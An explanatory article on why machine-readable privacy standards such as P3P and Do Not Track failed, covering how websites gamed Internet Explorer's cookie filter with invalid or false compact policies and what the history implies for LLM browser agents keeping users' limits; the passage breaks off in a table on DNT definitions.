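# Why machine-readable user preference standards failed, and what that means for AI agents

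## What is a machine-readable preference standard, and where does an AI agent fit?

A machine-readable preference standard is an agreed format for stating a privacy choice or a privacy practice in code, so that software can act on it without a person having to read anything. It is meant to let people decide once. Engineers, regulators and advertising companies have built several such standards for the web since the late 1990s. The best known are the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), Do Not Track (DNT), the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) and Global Privacy Control (GPC). Most websites ignored or evaded P3P and DNT. Cookie banners across Europe use the TCF, and GPC has legal force in some American states, but neither reliably gets people what they asked for.

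The main argument for automating the choice is the time it would take people to read privacy policies themselves. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Lorrie Faith Cranor, 2012) cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the policy of every site she visited, even if she read each one only once a year. Cranor chaired the group that wrote P3P, which was one attempt to save people that time.

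Software agents built on large language models now shop, book and fill in forms for people. Users also give them limits, such as a maximum amount to spend or an instruction to refuse all cookies. These limits raise the same question as the older preference standards, which is whether anyone can count on them.

### Requests, headers and cookies

When someone opens a web page, the browser sends a request to a server, which sends back a response. Both follow HTTP, the web's basic protocol, and both carry headers, which are short labelled lines that software reads and people normally don't see. A header can give the user's language, the type of browser, or a privacy preference. DNT is the line `DNT: 1`, and GPC is the line `Sec-GPC: 1`. Software that makes these requests on a person's behalf is called a user agent, which until recently meant a browser.

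HTTP itself keeps almost no information from one request to the next, so servers use cookies to do this. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), an updated specification, gives an example in which a server's response includes `Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`. The browser stores that string and returns it with later requests to the same server. This lets the server recognize the browser, which it must do to keep a user logged in.

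Cookies make it possible to track people across sites because a single page usually comes from many servers, although the visitor sees one site. Suppose a news page has a slot that an advertising company fills. The browser requests the advertisement from the company's server, and the company sets a cookie. This is called a third-party cookie because its domain differs from the one in the address bar. The next day, the same person looks at running shoes in an online shop that uses the same advertising company. The browser sends the cookie back, and the company can now link the two visits. MDN's *Third-party cookies*, a guide for web developers, describes the result across enough sites as a detailed profile of a user's browsing history, interests and habits.

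The order in which a page's parts load also matters. At the California Privacy Protection Agency's August 2026 session, *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026), the computer scientist Christo Wilson described a page that requests its text, images and fonts, then an analytics script, then an advertisement, and only then the software that manages the visitor's consent. By that point the advertising company may already have read its cookie, which makes it hard for the site's operator to honour a refusal even if they want to. A preference in a header avoids this problem because it arrives with the first request.

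### Four mechanisms that people confuse

Despite its name, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was mainly a language for websites to describe their privacy practices. When the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, announced the finished standard, it called P3P a "standardized set of multiple-choice questions" about those practices (W3C, 2002). A site published its answers in code, and the browser compared them with the user's preferences. Those preferences could stay on the user's computer, as rules written in a companion language called APPEL for the user's software to apply (Cover Pages, 2002). Because sites supplied the answers themselves, P3P was useful only to the extent that those answers were true.

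With DNT and GPC, the message travels the other way. The browser sends the user's request to every site it contacts, and the recipient decides what to do about it. This is a preference signal in the strict sense, and it blocks nothing itself. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) acknowledges that "merely expressing a preference does not imply that all recipients will comply." W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) describes a signal that is technically almost the same but is meant to work with laws that make the request enforceable.

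The TCF, run by the advertising trade body IAB Europe, is a standard for recording consent separately for each purpose, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The visitor answers a banner, and software turns the answers into a string that advertising companies receive. The TCF differs from a request like GPC in two ways. First, it is opt-in, so a company needs a yes before it relies on consent, whereas under an American opt-out law a company may sell the data unless the visitor opts out. Second, the website asks the visitor for consent, so whoever designs the question has some influence over the answer.

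Technical blocking doesn't require anyone's agreement. WebKit, Safari's engine, blocks all third-party cookies by default. Firefox gives third parties a separate cookie store for each site, so an advertising company cannot use those cookies to link a person's visit to a news site with their purchase from a shoe shop. According to MDN, Chrome still allows third-party cookies by default except in Incognito mode. Other tools block requests to known trackers.

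Blocking can break useful features, and it doesn't prevent every unwanted use of data. A company with a shop, a forum and a help site on separate domains may use a third-party cookie to keep customers signed in across all of them, and a browser has no technical way to tell that cookie from a tracking cookie. Trackers can also try to recognise a browser by its configuration, a method called fingerprinting. No browser setting can control what a shop does with an address a customer types into its order form, so the customer depends on the shop's promises and the law.

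Cranor and her colleague Sarah Spiekermann call the two approaches privacy by policy, which relies on companies to keep their promises, and privacy by architecture, which makes misuse physically difficult. Declarations, requests and consent records belong to the first. Some systems combine the two. In the best-known one, which went badly, Internet Explorer blocked or allowed third-party cookies based on what sites declared about them in P3P.

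| Standard | What it carries | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| P3P | A site's declaration of its practices | W3C standard in April 2002; working group closed in 2006 |
| DNT | A user's request not to be tracked | Work began in 2009; W3C ended it in January 2019 |
| TCF | A record of answers to a consent banner | Launched in 2018 |
| GPC | A user's request not to have data sold or shared | Proposed in April 2020; binding in California from January 2021; still a W3C draft in June 2026 |

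People keep proposing new standards. A July 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the body that maintains HTTP, would add a header for cookie choices so that sites could stop asking users the same question.

### The two positions of a browser agent

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) defines a browser agent as a browser combined with a model, usually a large language model. Software describes the current page to the model, the model returns an action such as clicking a link or filling in a box, and the browser carries it out. The process then repeats or stops. A user might tell the agent to buy a certain pair of shoes if it finds them for under $50. The agent will then visit shops the user never named and handle any obstacles on their sites, including cookie banners.

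The agent has two roles on that errand. In the first, the shop is the recipient of the user's choice, which the agent communicates as a browser would, by sending a GPC header or clicking "reject all". In the second, the agent is itself the recipient, because it has to keep to the user's stated limit of $50. The agent provider (the company that builds or runs the agent) is answerable for the agent's compliance.

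Ordinary browsers hardly raised this second issue. When GPC is switched on, the browser's code adds the header every time, without interpreting anything. Under a draft from the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, a user agent must put its user's interests ahead of its implementer's. A browser's design mostly determines whether it meets that requirement, but an agent can also fail to meet it halfway through a task.

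Two decades of websites ignoring preference signals is weak evidence that agents will ignore limits, because the failures have different causes. GPC has only one permitted value, and a website that ignores it often has revenue to lose by complying. An agent that exceeds a spending cap may gain nothing from it. The model may have misread the cap, lost track of it during a long task, or given more weight to finishing the purchase. Similarly, an agent's keeping to its caps is no evidence that a website will stop tracking once the agent has clicked "reject".

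Ukani and colleagues tested eight agents on cookie banners with "accept all" and "deny all" buttons, and four of the agents accepted everything in at least one setting. But the researchers had only asked for the cheapest price of shoes and had not told the agents to refuse cookies. The test therefore measured what agents do when a user has expressed no preference, not whether they disobey one.

Some instructions work only if both the agent and the website follow them. If a user says "deny all cookies", the agent must click the right button and the website must then act on the click. As a hypothetical example, if an agent clicks correctly nine times in ten and websites comply half the time, the user gets what they wanted on 45 percent of visits, assuming the two failures are independent. Improving the agent alone could raise that figure to at most 50 percent.

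### Four tests

Cranor's history of P3P supplies most of what one needs to judge any such scheme, whether the recipient is a website or an agent.

Recipients need reasons to adopt a preference standard. Cranor thinks the lack of such reasons was arguably a larger barrier for P3P than its vocabulary or technology. By the time P3P was ready in 2002, pressure from the US government had eased and industry had largely lost interest.

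A preference standard also needs an enforcer who checks compliance and can punish violations. As of June 2012, ten years after P3P became a standard, Cranor knew of no public enforcement action based on it.

Expressiveness is whether the format can convey what users want to say and what recipients need to know. Critics said P3P was too complicated and also that it didn't let companies describe their practices accurately. GPC, at the other extreme, has a single value. Its drafters deliberately provided no way to extend it, because programmers tend to check for an exact string and an extension would break that check. Plain-language instructions to an agent can express nearly anything, so the difficulty shifts from designing the format to interpreting the instructions.

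The last test is resistance to gaming, which means that a recipient can't get the rewards of compliance without complying. Internet Explorer's scheme let many recipients do so by declaring practices they didn't follow. Cranor warns that the first and last tests can conflict, because if adopting a protocol brings a real advantage, companies also have an incentive to misrepresent their practices, and enforcement becomes critical.

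### When honouring a signal pays

A toy rule, for illustration only, puts some of this in one line. A recipient that weighs only cost honours a signal when

p × F + G > L

Here p is the chance of being caught and punished for ignoring the signal, F is the penalty, G is the gain from honouring the signal (such as customer trust or access to a browser's users), and L is the revenue lost by doing so.

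Here is an example with invented numbers. A website gets two million visits a year from people who send a signal, and honouring it costs the site five cents of advertising revenue per visit, so L is $100,000. G is $30,000 and F is $1 million. If p is 2 percent, the left side is $20,000 + $30,000 = $50,000, which is less than L, so the site ignores the signal. The two sides are equal at p = 7 percent. At 8 percent, the left side is $110,000, so the site does better by honouring the signal.

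The result changes if a site can pretend to honour the signal. Such a site collects G and keeps L, risking only the penalty, so its payoff is G − p × F, compared with G − L for an honest site. Both receive G, so rewards for adoption don't make honesty more attractive than pretending. Honesty has the higher payoff only if p × F > L. In the example, that requires p above 10 percent, if pretending is as easy to detect as open refusal. When p is between 7 and 10 percent, the site does better by complying than by refusing openly, but better still by pretending.

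Wider use can also make refusing a signal more attractive. If twice as many visitors send it, L doubles to $200,000, and the chance of punishment at which open refusal breaks even rises from 7 to 17 percent, unless the penalty or the gain also grows. PPC Land reports that California will require browser makers to offer an opt-out setting from January 2027, so this could soon matter in practice.

The rule has no term for expressiveness, though a crude signal can raise L by ruling out uses of data that the user would have accepted. The rule also assumes that the recipient chooses whether to comply. Wilson's late-loading consent software shows how a website can fail to comply unintentionally, and so can an agent whose model misreads a spending cap. For agents, the rule fits the provider better than the model. A company deciding how much to spend on making its agent keep to users' limits faces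 something like p, F, G and L, where L is the cost of the work and any business lost by doing it.

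## What could P3P say, and how did websites defeat it?

P3P let a website describe how it handled personal data in far more detail than a one-line signal like GPC can carry. The full version of this description was a file in XML, a general format for structured text, and the compact version was a string of short codes sent with a cookie. Internet Explorer used only the compact version to decide which cookies to block, so websites had reason to game that version.

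### The full policy

A full policy began with the company's name, a link to its ordinary written policy and one of six answers about how much of their own data people could see. It could also name a body that would hear complaints. The rest was a series of "statements", each covering one set of data. For each statement, the company chose from lists of 17 data categories, 12 purposes for collecting the data, 6 types of recipient and 5 options for how long it would keep the data. A site could mark most purposes and recipients as opt-in or opt-out.

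*A P3P Preference Exchange Language 1.0 (APPEL1.0)* (Cranor, Langheinrich and Marchiori, 2002) gives a sample policy for an imaginary shop. The first statement covers cookies, visitors' tastes, their gender and, if they choose to give it, information about their home. The shop uses this data to customize the site and for development, shares it only with its own agents, and keeps it no longer than those purposes require. The second statement covers the pages people visit and the browser they use. The shop uses this data to run and improve the site, and keeps it indefinitely. Having separate statements lets the shop keep its logs indefinitely without implying that it does the same with information about visitors' homes.

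A browser that fully supported P3P would first fetch a small index file listing which policy applied to each part of the site, and then fetch the relevant policy. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) describes a shopper called Claudia who has asked her browser to warn her whenever a site wants her telephone number. She browses the catalogue without interruption and sees a warning only at the checkout. She could instead have asked for a warning only if the shop planned to pass the number on or use it for something besides her order.

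Sites declared only the practices they engaged in, so leaving one out amounted to denying it. The specification prohibited false or misleading policies but had no technical means of making a site do what it declared.

P3P's vocabulary was a compromise. Some members of the working group thought people only wanted to know whether a site shared their data. Companies wanted to distinguish between kinds of sharing because they expected customers to mind some less than others. At one point Cranor counted about three dozen proposed types of data recipient. The group settled on six, and when she later built software to display the policies, she found no use for more than three.

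### Writing down the user's side

The original plan was for browsers to negotiate with websites over privacy. The working group dropped this because it was complicated, industry wasn't interested, and there were concerns that consumers wouldn't benefit. That left users with the rule language APPEL. The user's software checks their rules in order and applies the first one that matches the site's policy. Depending on the rule, the software requests the page normally, requests it while sending as little information as possible, or blocks it. Any rule can also require the software to ask the user first.

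The APPEL draft includes a worked set of five rules:

1. Block any site that passes contact details, demographic data or unique identifiers to third parties.
2. Accept the user's own bank if it keeps the data to itself and its agents.
3. Accept sites that collect only browser type and pages visited, if they name someone who handles disputes.
4. Ask the user about sites that want only her name, for purposes other than marketing, and that have assurances from two named organizations.
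5. For everything else, ask, and send only the headers that are strictly necessary.

The order of the rules matters because if the fifth came first, the browser would ask about every site. The first rule is also stricter than it looks, because its list of third parties includes delivery companies that may use an address for purposes other than delivery. A user with these rules couldn't order from a shop that honestly declared such a courier unless she overrode the block.

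APPEL also had a logical defect, which W3C's *Future work proposal P3P* acknowledged. A rule could match one policy and miss another that meant the same thing but was coded differently. *An XPath-based Preference Language for P3P*, a 2003 conference paper, proposed a replacement because of "subtle interactions" between P3P and APPEL. APPEL never got past the draft stage. Internet Explorer used its own format for imported preferences and applied them only to compact policies.

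### A compact policy, token by token

The compact policy was optional. It was meant to save time by letting the browser judge a cookie without fetching the full file. A site that used one also had to publish a full policy, and had to make its compact statements "in good faith". Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, list the codes, called tokens, with plain-language translations. The following string, which they found 359 times, is short and formally valid:

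`CP="NOI DEVa TAIa OUR BUS UNI STA"`

| Token | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NOI | Access | The site keeps no information identified with the visitor |
| DEVa | Purpose | Research and development, without connecting the data to the visitor; the "a" means always |
| TAIa | Purpose | Customizing the site for the current visit only; always |
| OUR | Recipient | Only companies that help fulfil the visitor's requests, and that may not use the data for anything else |
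| BUS | Retention | The full privacy policy explains how long the site keeps the data |
| UNI | Category | Login names and other identifiers |
| STA | Category | Cookies and similar mechanisms |

An "i" or "o" in place of the "a" would mean opt-in or opt-out. Unless a site declared that it collected no identifiable data, its string needed at least one token each for access, purpose, recipient, retention and category.

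The compact policy didn't keep the full policy's statements separate. Suppose a site shares anonymous information about people's tastes but keeps their contact details to itself. Its full policy can describe the two practices separately, but its compact policy runs all the tokens together, so the site appears to share everything. Cranor concedes that this made it hard for companies to be accurate without seeming to use data far more widely than they did. A company with a fairly careful policy could therefore have its cookies blocked because it described that policy honestly.

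### Who adopted P3P, and why so few

When P3P became a standard in April 2002, six of the top 10 websites and 30 percent of the top 100 had it in some form, according to figures from Cranor in KDnuggets' *W3C approves P3P (Platform for Privacy Preferences)* (2002). A 2003 survey that Leon and colleagues cite found P3P on about 10 percent of 5,739 websites. It never spread widely beyond popular sites and companies that relied on third-party cookies.

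Many of the policies were also faulty. About a third of the full policies in the 2003 survey had technical errors. Cranor and others later found syntax errors in 73 percent of 14,720 full policies. They also compared the P3P code with the written privacy policy at 21 popular sites and found conflicts at every one.

Rigo Wenning, W3C's legal counsel, blamed the browser makers. "We did not manage to convince the browsers, that's the big failure," he told Out-Law (2009), a legal news service. In his view, the sites had supplied the information and the browsers did nothing with it. The record on browsers supports him, since Firefox, Safari and Chrome never implemented P3P. Netscape 7 and Internet Explorer did, but Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) Standards Support Document* explains that Internet Explorer 7 to 11 downloaded a full policy only if the user asked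 to see it. These versions never checked the policy against the user's preferences, so they would not have warned Claudia about her telephone number.

Some evidence suggests that people would have used the information if browsers had shown it. In one experiment that Cranor describes, 89 people each bought two items online with their own credit cards. The researchers had arranged the prices so that the shops with the best privacy policies charged the most. Without privacy ratings, most participants chose the cheapest shop. When the search results showed ratings generated from P3P policies, a significant number paid extra for more privacy, especially for the item that the researchers had chosen as sensitive. This was a laboratory study with the ratings in plain view, so it probably overstates what people would do at home, but it is some evidence that people cared about privacy.

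Wenning's account is too generous to the websites. In 2003, nine in ten sites had no P3P policy for a browser to display, and many of the policies that did exist were broken. Sites might have corrected their policies if customers had been able to see them, but no large browser tried displaying every policy.

Complexity is another common explanation. Policy authors did get confused. Commercial sites claimed a "historical" purpose that was meant for government archives, and many authors couldn't tell the four kinds of profiling apart. Internet Explorer had bugs in how it displayed full policies, and Cranor saw her students make similar errors when they built P3P software. But she also notes that P3P wasn't very complicated for a protocol, and that few critics who called it inexpressive could name a practice it didn't cover. Complexity can explain why a site misplaced a code, but not why a company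 published one made-up word.

The lack of any legal duty explains more. Advertising networks adopted P3P widely once Internet Explorer gave them a reason to, which supports Cranor's emphasis on incentives. From 1999 on, some privacy advocates complained that industry groups were using P3P "as an excuse to delay the progress of genuine enforceable privacy rights" in the United States. Its supporters replied that it was meant to complement legal rights, not replace them. Industry's interest did fade when government pressure eased, which fits the critics' account but also fits the view that companies only adopt disclosure schemes under pressure. No one knows whether Congress would have passed a privacy law without P3P.

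### Internet Explorer's cookie filter

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in late August 2001, several months before W3C finished the standard. By October, according to eWeek's *IE* (2001), its default blocking of some cookies was causing headaches for internet companies. Microsoft (2001) had explained that the browser would accept, downgrade or deny a cookie depending on where it came from and what its compact policy contained. There were six privacy levels. Most people never changed the default, "Medium", which worked like this in versions 6, 7 and 8:

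1. The browser checks whether the cookie comes from the site in the address bar (a first-party cookie) or from a third party.
2. If a third-party cookie has no compact policy, the browser rejects it.
3. If there is a compact policy, the browser searches it for combinations of tokens on a list that Microsoft considered "unsatisfactory". Broadly, these declare that the site collects personally identifiable information and gives people no choice about its use.
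4. If it finds such a combination, it rejects a third-party cookie. It keeps a first-party cookie only until the user closes the browser.
5. If it doesn't find one, it lets the cookie through.

The third step was weak because the browser looked only for bad combinations of tokens. It ignored tokens it didn't recognize and didn't check for missing required tokens or contradictions. If three advertising companies all used people's phone numbers for telemarketing and offered no opt-out, the browser would reject cookies from one that sent no policy and one that declared its practices honestly. It would accept a cookie from the third if that company sent the word "banana" as its policy.

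Companies could also get a policy past Internet Explorer without using a made-up word. Leon and colleagues found 24 copies of a policy that declared telemarketing and other marketing contact as standing purposes, but listed no contact details among the data collected. The policy contradicted itself, since a company can't telephone people without their numbers. Internet Explorer accepted it because it would have rejected the marketing purposes in combination with contact details, and the policy declared only the purposes.

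Dean Hachamovitch, who ran Internet Explorer at Microsoft, later traced the loophole to the P3P standard. According to Out-Law, he said the standard had browsers ignore undefined policies to leave room for future advances. This rule sensibly keeps new tokens from breaking old browsers, but it is a bad rule once the format controls access to something valuable. Microsoft could have required every policy to contain the compulsory tokens and still ignored any extra ones.

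Microsoft granted access based on a site's label without checking that the label was true, so companies wrote whatever labels would gain them access. In terms of the rule p × F + G > L, Microsoft had created a large gain from appearing to comply, while the chance of punishment for a false label stayed close to zero. An AI agent that chose shops by what they declared about themselves would give them the same incentive to make false declarations.

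### What 33,139 websites sent

Leon and colleagues measured how widespread this was. They assembled 55,636 web addresses, mostly from the cache of a privacy search engine that Cranor's group ran. The list also included the 100 most-visited sites, 75 advertising networks and 3,417 sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe. In August 2010 their software visited every address and collected compact policies from 33,139 of them.

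It tested each policy for invalid tokens, missing tokens and contradictions, and found at least one of these errors in 11,176 policies, or 34 percent. Missing tokens were the most common error, affecting 19 percent of all policies, while 12 percent had invalid tokens. The researchers didn't count one frequent error, an unnecessary "a" after the token CUR, because it didn't change the meaning. They called their count a lower bound because software can't tell whether a well-formed policy is true.

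The 34 percent error rate needs careful interpretation because a few hosting companies account for many of the addresses. One of them, tripod.com, supplied 23 percent of all the faulty policies. The error rate falls to 24 percent when counted by domain. The addresses were also not a random sample of the web.

Internet Explorer's default setting would have treated all but 381 of the 33,139 policies as satisfactory, including about 98 percent of the faulty ones. Rejecting every policy with a detectable error would have raised the share rejected in third-party use from 1 percent to about 34 percent.

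Some of the biggest sites sent compact policies that didn't describe their data practices. Amazon's was just `AMZN`, and its film database, IMDb, sent `IMDB`. Facebook's was `HONK` in 2009. By 2010 Facebook had changed it to `DSP LAW`, two valid tokens meaning that there were ways to resolve disputes and that a law might determine the remedies. Neither token described what Facebook collected or how it used the data. Of the 100 most-visited sites, 48 sent compact policies, and 21 of those policies contained errors. Only seven of the 48 sites had the full policy that the standard required.

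Of the 391 TRUSTe-certified sites with compact policies, 134 had errors in them, the same 34 percent as in the whole sample. TRUSTe told its critics that its routine review didn't cover P3P and that it didn't expect to change this. Its president, Fran Maier, said that P3P had become irrelevant because it was hard to implement and consumers ignored it, and that this had encouraged non-compliance.

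### Telling mistakes from evasion

Many errors were clearly accidents. People typed `TIA` for `TAI` and `OPT` for `OTP`, or ran tokens together without spaces. Some used `CUS`, a customization code that appeared in early drafts but was dropped from the final standard. Microsoft's own site used it, and Microsoft's documentation lists it among the tokens that Internet Explorer supported. Other sites declared that they collected nothing identifiable, then listed email addresses among the data they collected. Leon and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote those policies didn't realize an email address can identify someone.

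Whether a site bothered to publish a full policy is a better clue to its intent. The percentages in the last two rows are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Compact policy | Number found | Share with a full policy |
|---|---|---|
| No detectable error | 21,963 | 27% |
| Declares decisions about individuals but lists no identifying data | 1,059 | 40% |
| Declares no identifiable data, then contradicts this | 366 | 35% |
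| Invalid tokens | 3,839 | 7% |
| Missing tokens | 6,402 | 7% |
| `CAO PSA OUR` | 2,756 | 1% |
| The string from an O'Reilly blog post | 4,360 | 0.3% |

Sites that contradicted themselves in those two ways were more likely to have a full policy than sites with no detectable error. Their operators seem to have tried to follow the standard and misunderstood it. Most sites with missing or made-up tokens hadn't implemented the rest of P3P, which suggests that their operators only wanted their cookies accepted. Leon and colleagues conclude that most errors came from operators writing policies to get past the filter without regard to accuracy.

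The string `CAO PSA OUR` came from a Microsoft support page, which recommended it as a workaround for a problem in Internet Explorer. The browser treated a page inside a frame as a third party even when it belonged to the same site, so it blocked cookies that websites needed. The string has no tokens for retention or data categories, so it was invalid under the standard that Internet Explorer was supposed to apply. Many of those who copied it were probably trying to repair a broken page, but the declaration they published had nothing to do with their practices. Microsoft removed the support page shortly after the study came out.

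The O'Reilly string is more troubling because it had no detectable errors. A June 2002 blog post, published two months after P3P became a standard, promised that the string "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting". Some of the string's tokens mean that the site keeps no information identified with the visitor. Leon and colleagues looked closely at 30 sites that used it. Fifteen had no written privacy policy they could find, and at the other 15 the written policy didn't properly match the string. Even a stricter browser would have accepted the string. The researchers acknowledge that if Internet Explorer had checked for errors, companies would have corrected them but might have switched to false statements that software can't detect. Together, the faulty policies and the copies of this string make up 47 percent of the sample.

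Some of the advice was good. On a popular question-and-answer site, one contributor told web developers that a false P3P header meant "purposefully lying to your users". The sample string came with a warning that developers' own headers had to be truthful. The researchers found no copies of that sample. They credit the warning, although it's also possible that few people read the advice.

### Google, Facebook and the 2012 dispute

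After the study appeared, Facebook replaced its tokens with an English sentence beginning "Facebook does not have a P3P policy" and a link to an explanation. There, Facebook explained that W3C had suspended work on the standard and that most modern browsers didn't fully support it. All of this was accurate, but Internet Explorer looked for tokens where the sentence was, recognized none of the words, and accepted the cookie. Cranor thought the browser would probably have blocked the cookie if Facebook had translated its practices faithfully into tokens, partly because Facebook offered no way to opt out of tracking and partly because the compact format overstated what companies did.

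Amazon switched to a compact policy that appeared to be valid. It replaced its full policy with a note saying that P3P's "binary limitations" prevented it from describing its practices adequately. Cranor wasn't sure what Amazon meant, but thought the company might be uncomfortable with multiple-choice answers. If the new compact policy matched Amazon's actual use of cookies, Amazon was no longer evading the filter, though it still didn't comply with P3P.

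The general press picked up the issue in February 2012. Just after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was getting around the cookie settings in Apple's Safari browser, Hachamovitch published a blog post accusing Google of bypassing Internet Explorer's settings too. Google's compact policy, like Facebook's, was a sentence saying that it wasn't a P3P policy.

Google called Microsoft's technology "widely non-operational" (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft Accuses Google of Bypassing IE Privacy Settings*). Rachel Whetstone, Google's head of communications and policy, said it was "impractical to comply with Microsoft's request while providing modern web functionality", in a statement Barnes (2012) passed on to a W3C mailing list. She added that Internet Explorer's approach broke Facebook's "Like" buttons and Google account sign-in on other sites (DV Hardware, *Microsoft complains Google bypasses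 IE9 privacy settings*).

Google had a point about the technology. A "Like" button needs a third-party cookie to identify who is clicking, and P3P's designers hadn't anticipated social networks. Microsoft was poorly placed to complain, since its own msn.com and live.com sent invalid policies. But none of this explains why Google had to send a policy, since a company that rejects P3P can leave the header out. Internet Explorer would then have blocked Google's third-party cookies, which was the purpose of the default setting. Google's sentence was honest to anyone who looked it up, but hardly anyone did, and the browser treated it exactly as it treated `HONK`.

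### Regulators, courts and the end of P3P

At a 2002 W3C workshop, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding, as a statement to consumers "on which they can be expected to rely". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and had already done so over misleading written privacy policies. Leon and colleagues thought false machine-readable policies appeared to fall under the same power. But the FTC had not used that power against P3P policies when Cranor wrote, and she noted that the agency didn't have enough staff to pursue every complaint.

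A regulator would have found some cases easier than others. The video site Hulu sent a token meaning that it kept nothing that could identify a visitor, while its written policy said it might link people's use of the service to identifiable information. Hulu's token was a false statement in the ordinary sense. `AMZN` is harder to call false because it has no meaning in P3P, so a regulator would have had to argue that sending it misled people through their browsers.

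Private lawsuits had achieved little by the middle of 2012. In March 2011 Amazon customers filed a class action alleging, among other things, that its compact policy got around their browser settings. A judge dismissed it that December, largely because they hadn't alleged any harm. They revised the complaint, and in June 2012 the judge let one claim go ahead. Users sued Facebook in February 2012 and Google in March. The *Token Attempt* paper is on the court file in *In Re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation*. The first Amazon ruling exposed a difficulty with leaving enforcement to users. A person whose browser accepts a cookie she meant to block usually has no loss she can measure in money, even if the same thing happens to millions of others.

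The P3P working group closed in 2006 for lack of support, leaving version 1.1 unfinished. That version included a proposed repair for the compact format and a section on sanity-checking policies. Cranor wrote that by 2012 the industry had all but given up on P3P but couldn't abandon it completely while Internet Explorer's filter still depended on it. Microsoft still listed P3P support in Internet Explorer 11, the last version its documentation covers. W3C formally retired version 1.1 on 30 August 2018, and its *P3P Specification Working Group* page now lists the original standard and APPEL as retired too.

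## Why did Do Not Track never get an agreed meaning?

DNT was a single character, unlike P3P's large vocabulary, and took minutes to add to a browser. A W3C working group then met from 2011 to 2019 without agreeing on what a website had to do when it received the signal.

The idea of Do Not Track dates from 2007, when ten American consumer and privacy groups called for a national list modelled on the Do Not Call list for telemarketing. The list would have named the domains of advertisers that tracked people, so that browsers could avoid contacting them, according to *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020). The list was never created. In July 2009, the security researchers Christopher Soghoian, Sid Stamm and Dan Kaminsky produced a Firefox add-on that instead sent every server a request not to be tracked. Until then, according to PPC Land, people had to get a separate opt-out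 cookie from each advertising network, and clearing their cookies deleted all of these opt-outs.

The prototype sent two headers, `X-Behavioral-Ad-Opt-Out: 1` and `X-Do-Not-Track: 1`. Soghoian wanted both because many companies let people opt out of advertisements based on their behaviour, but not out of the tracking itself. Browser makers kept only the request not to track. A long argument followed over whether DNT meant "do not target" or "do not collect", a distinction the prototype had already made by using separate headers.

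Firefox added the Do Not Track setting in January 2011, Internet Explorer in March, Safari in April and Chrome in November 2012. Soghoian pointed out in 2011 that no advertising network had yet agreed even to look for the header.

### The header, the reply and the exceptions

In the final specification, `DNT: 1` meant that the user preferred not to be tracked on this request, and `DNT: 0` meant that they preferred to allow it. If the user had made no choice, the preference was "unset" and the browser sent no DNT header. Browsers had to offer at least "unset" and `DNT: 1`, with "unset" as the default. Unless the law required otherwise, the server's operator could decide how to interpret a missing header.

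A website could reply with a one-character tracking status, either in a response header called `Tk` or in a file at a standard address on the site, `/.well-known/dnt/`. The letter C, for example, meant that the site believed it had the user's consent to track. A site could also name the set of rules it claimed to follow. The DNT specification covered how a site should report its compliance but left the rules themselves to a companion document. As W3C (2012) described it in an early draft, that document would define the meaning of the preference and set out what companies had to do.

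Users could also grant exceptions. Suppose Ana has turned DNT on but agrees that an audience-measurement company may follow her on a news site. The news site's code asks her browser to store that pair of domains. The browser then sends the company `DNT: 0` when the company's content appears on the news site, but still sends it `DNT: 1` on a medical site. Ana can delete the exception later, and the news site may not restore it without asking her again. Sites were technically able to store an exception without asking the user, but the drafters assumed that the "social and regulatory environment" would punish sites that did so.

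This engineering was competent and made DNT more flexible than its single digit suggests. The group could finish it because none of it required anyone to collect less data.

### An advertising network that stops targeting but keeps collecting

The working group grew out of a workshop at Princeton in April 2011 and first met that September. Its members included consumer groups, browser makers, academics and advertising companies. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), written by the group's two chairs, records what the members disagreed about.

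Suppose an advertising network has put a cookie with the number 1234 in Ana's browser. She reads reviews of off-road vehicles, orders flowers and looks up a medical symptom. The network logs the address of each page under 1234, infers her interests and chooses advertisements to match. Ana then turns on Do Not Track.

If DNT means "do not target", the network stops choosing advertisements based on Ana's interests but keeps adding to its log. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of American advertising trade groups, already ran an opt-out of this kind. Consumer groups, Mozilla, European regulators and the FTC all wanted some version of "do not collect", which would require the network to stop keeping the log. Ana would see untargeted advertisements either way, so she couldn't tell from her screen which meaning the network had adopted.

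The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said the log mattered even if nobody used it for advertising, because governments can demand it through legal process, companies can change their policies, and data that a company considers anonymous may turn out to be identifiable. Advertisers replied that they needed detailed records for other purposes. Some members said security work could require data for years. Proving to a client that its advertisements had run typically took a year of records, and a representative of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) said accounting law required up to seven years.

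Each of those purposes is reasonable, but together they would have kept most of the log for years in the same database that marketing staff used, with access controls to keep those staff from seeing the detailed addresses. Several consumer advocates decided they couldn't support that. At least one of the requirements was also less strict than it looked, since the body that expected a year of advertising records had waived the rule for companies that requested it for privacy reasons.

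In one attempted compromise, EFF, Mozilla and researchers at Stanford proposed in 2012 that advertising networks sort people into groups of at least 1,024 and use a cookie that identified the group but not the person. Someone interested in off-road vehicles would still see advertisements for them, along with at least 1,023 other people. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but wouldn't give up unique identifiers for individuals.

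In June 2013 the DAA proposed its own text, in which tracking covered only the domains or addresses that someone visited across unaffiliated websites, linked to that person or device. Once an advertising network had deleted the addresses, whatever data remained didn't count as tracking. Shane Wiley of Yahoo gave the group an example in which cookie 1234 might have a score of 4 for interest in off-road vehicles and 14 for intending to buy flowers. The network could keep using these scores to choose a person's advertisements even with DNT switched on, which gave users less protection than the DAA's existing opt-out. The chairs thought the definition also seemed to leave out retargeting, in which a person who has visited only one shop's website sees advertisements for its products on other sites.

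| Version | Records of pages that Ana visits | Advertisements based on her interests |
|---|---|---|
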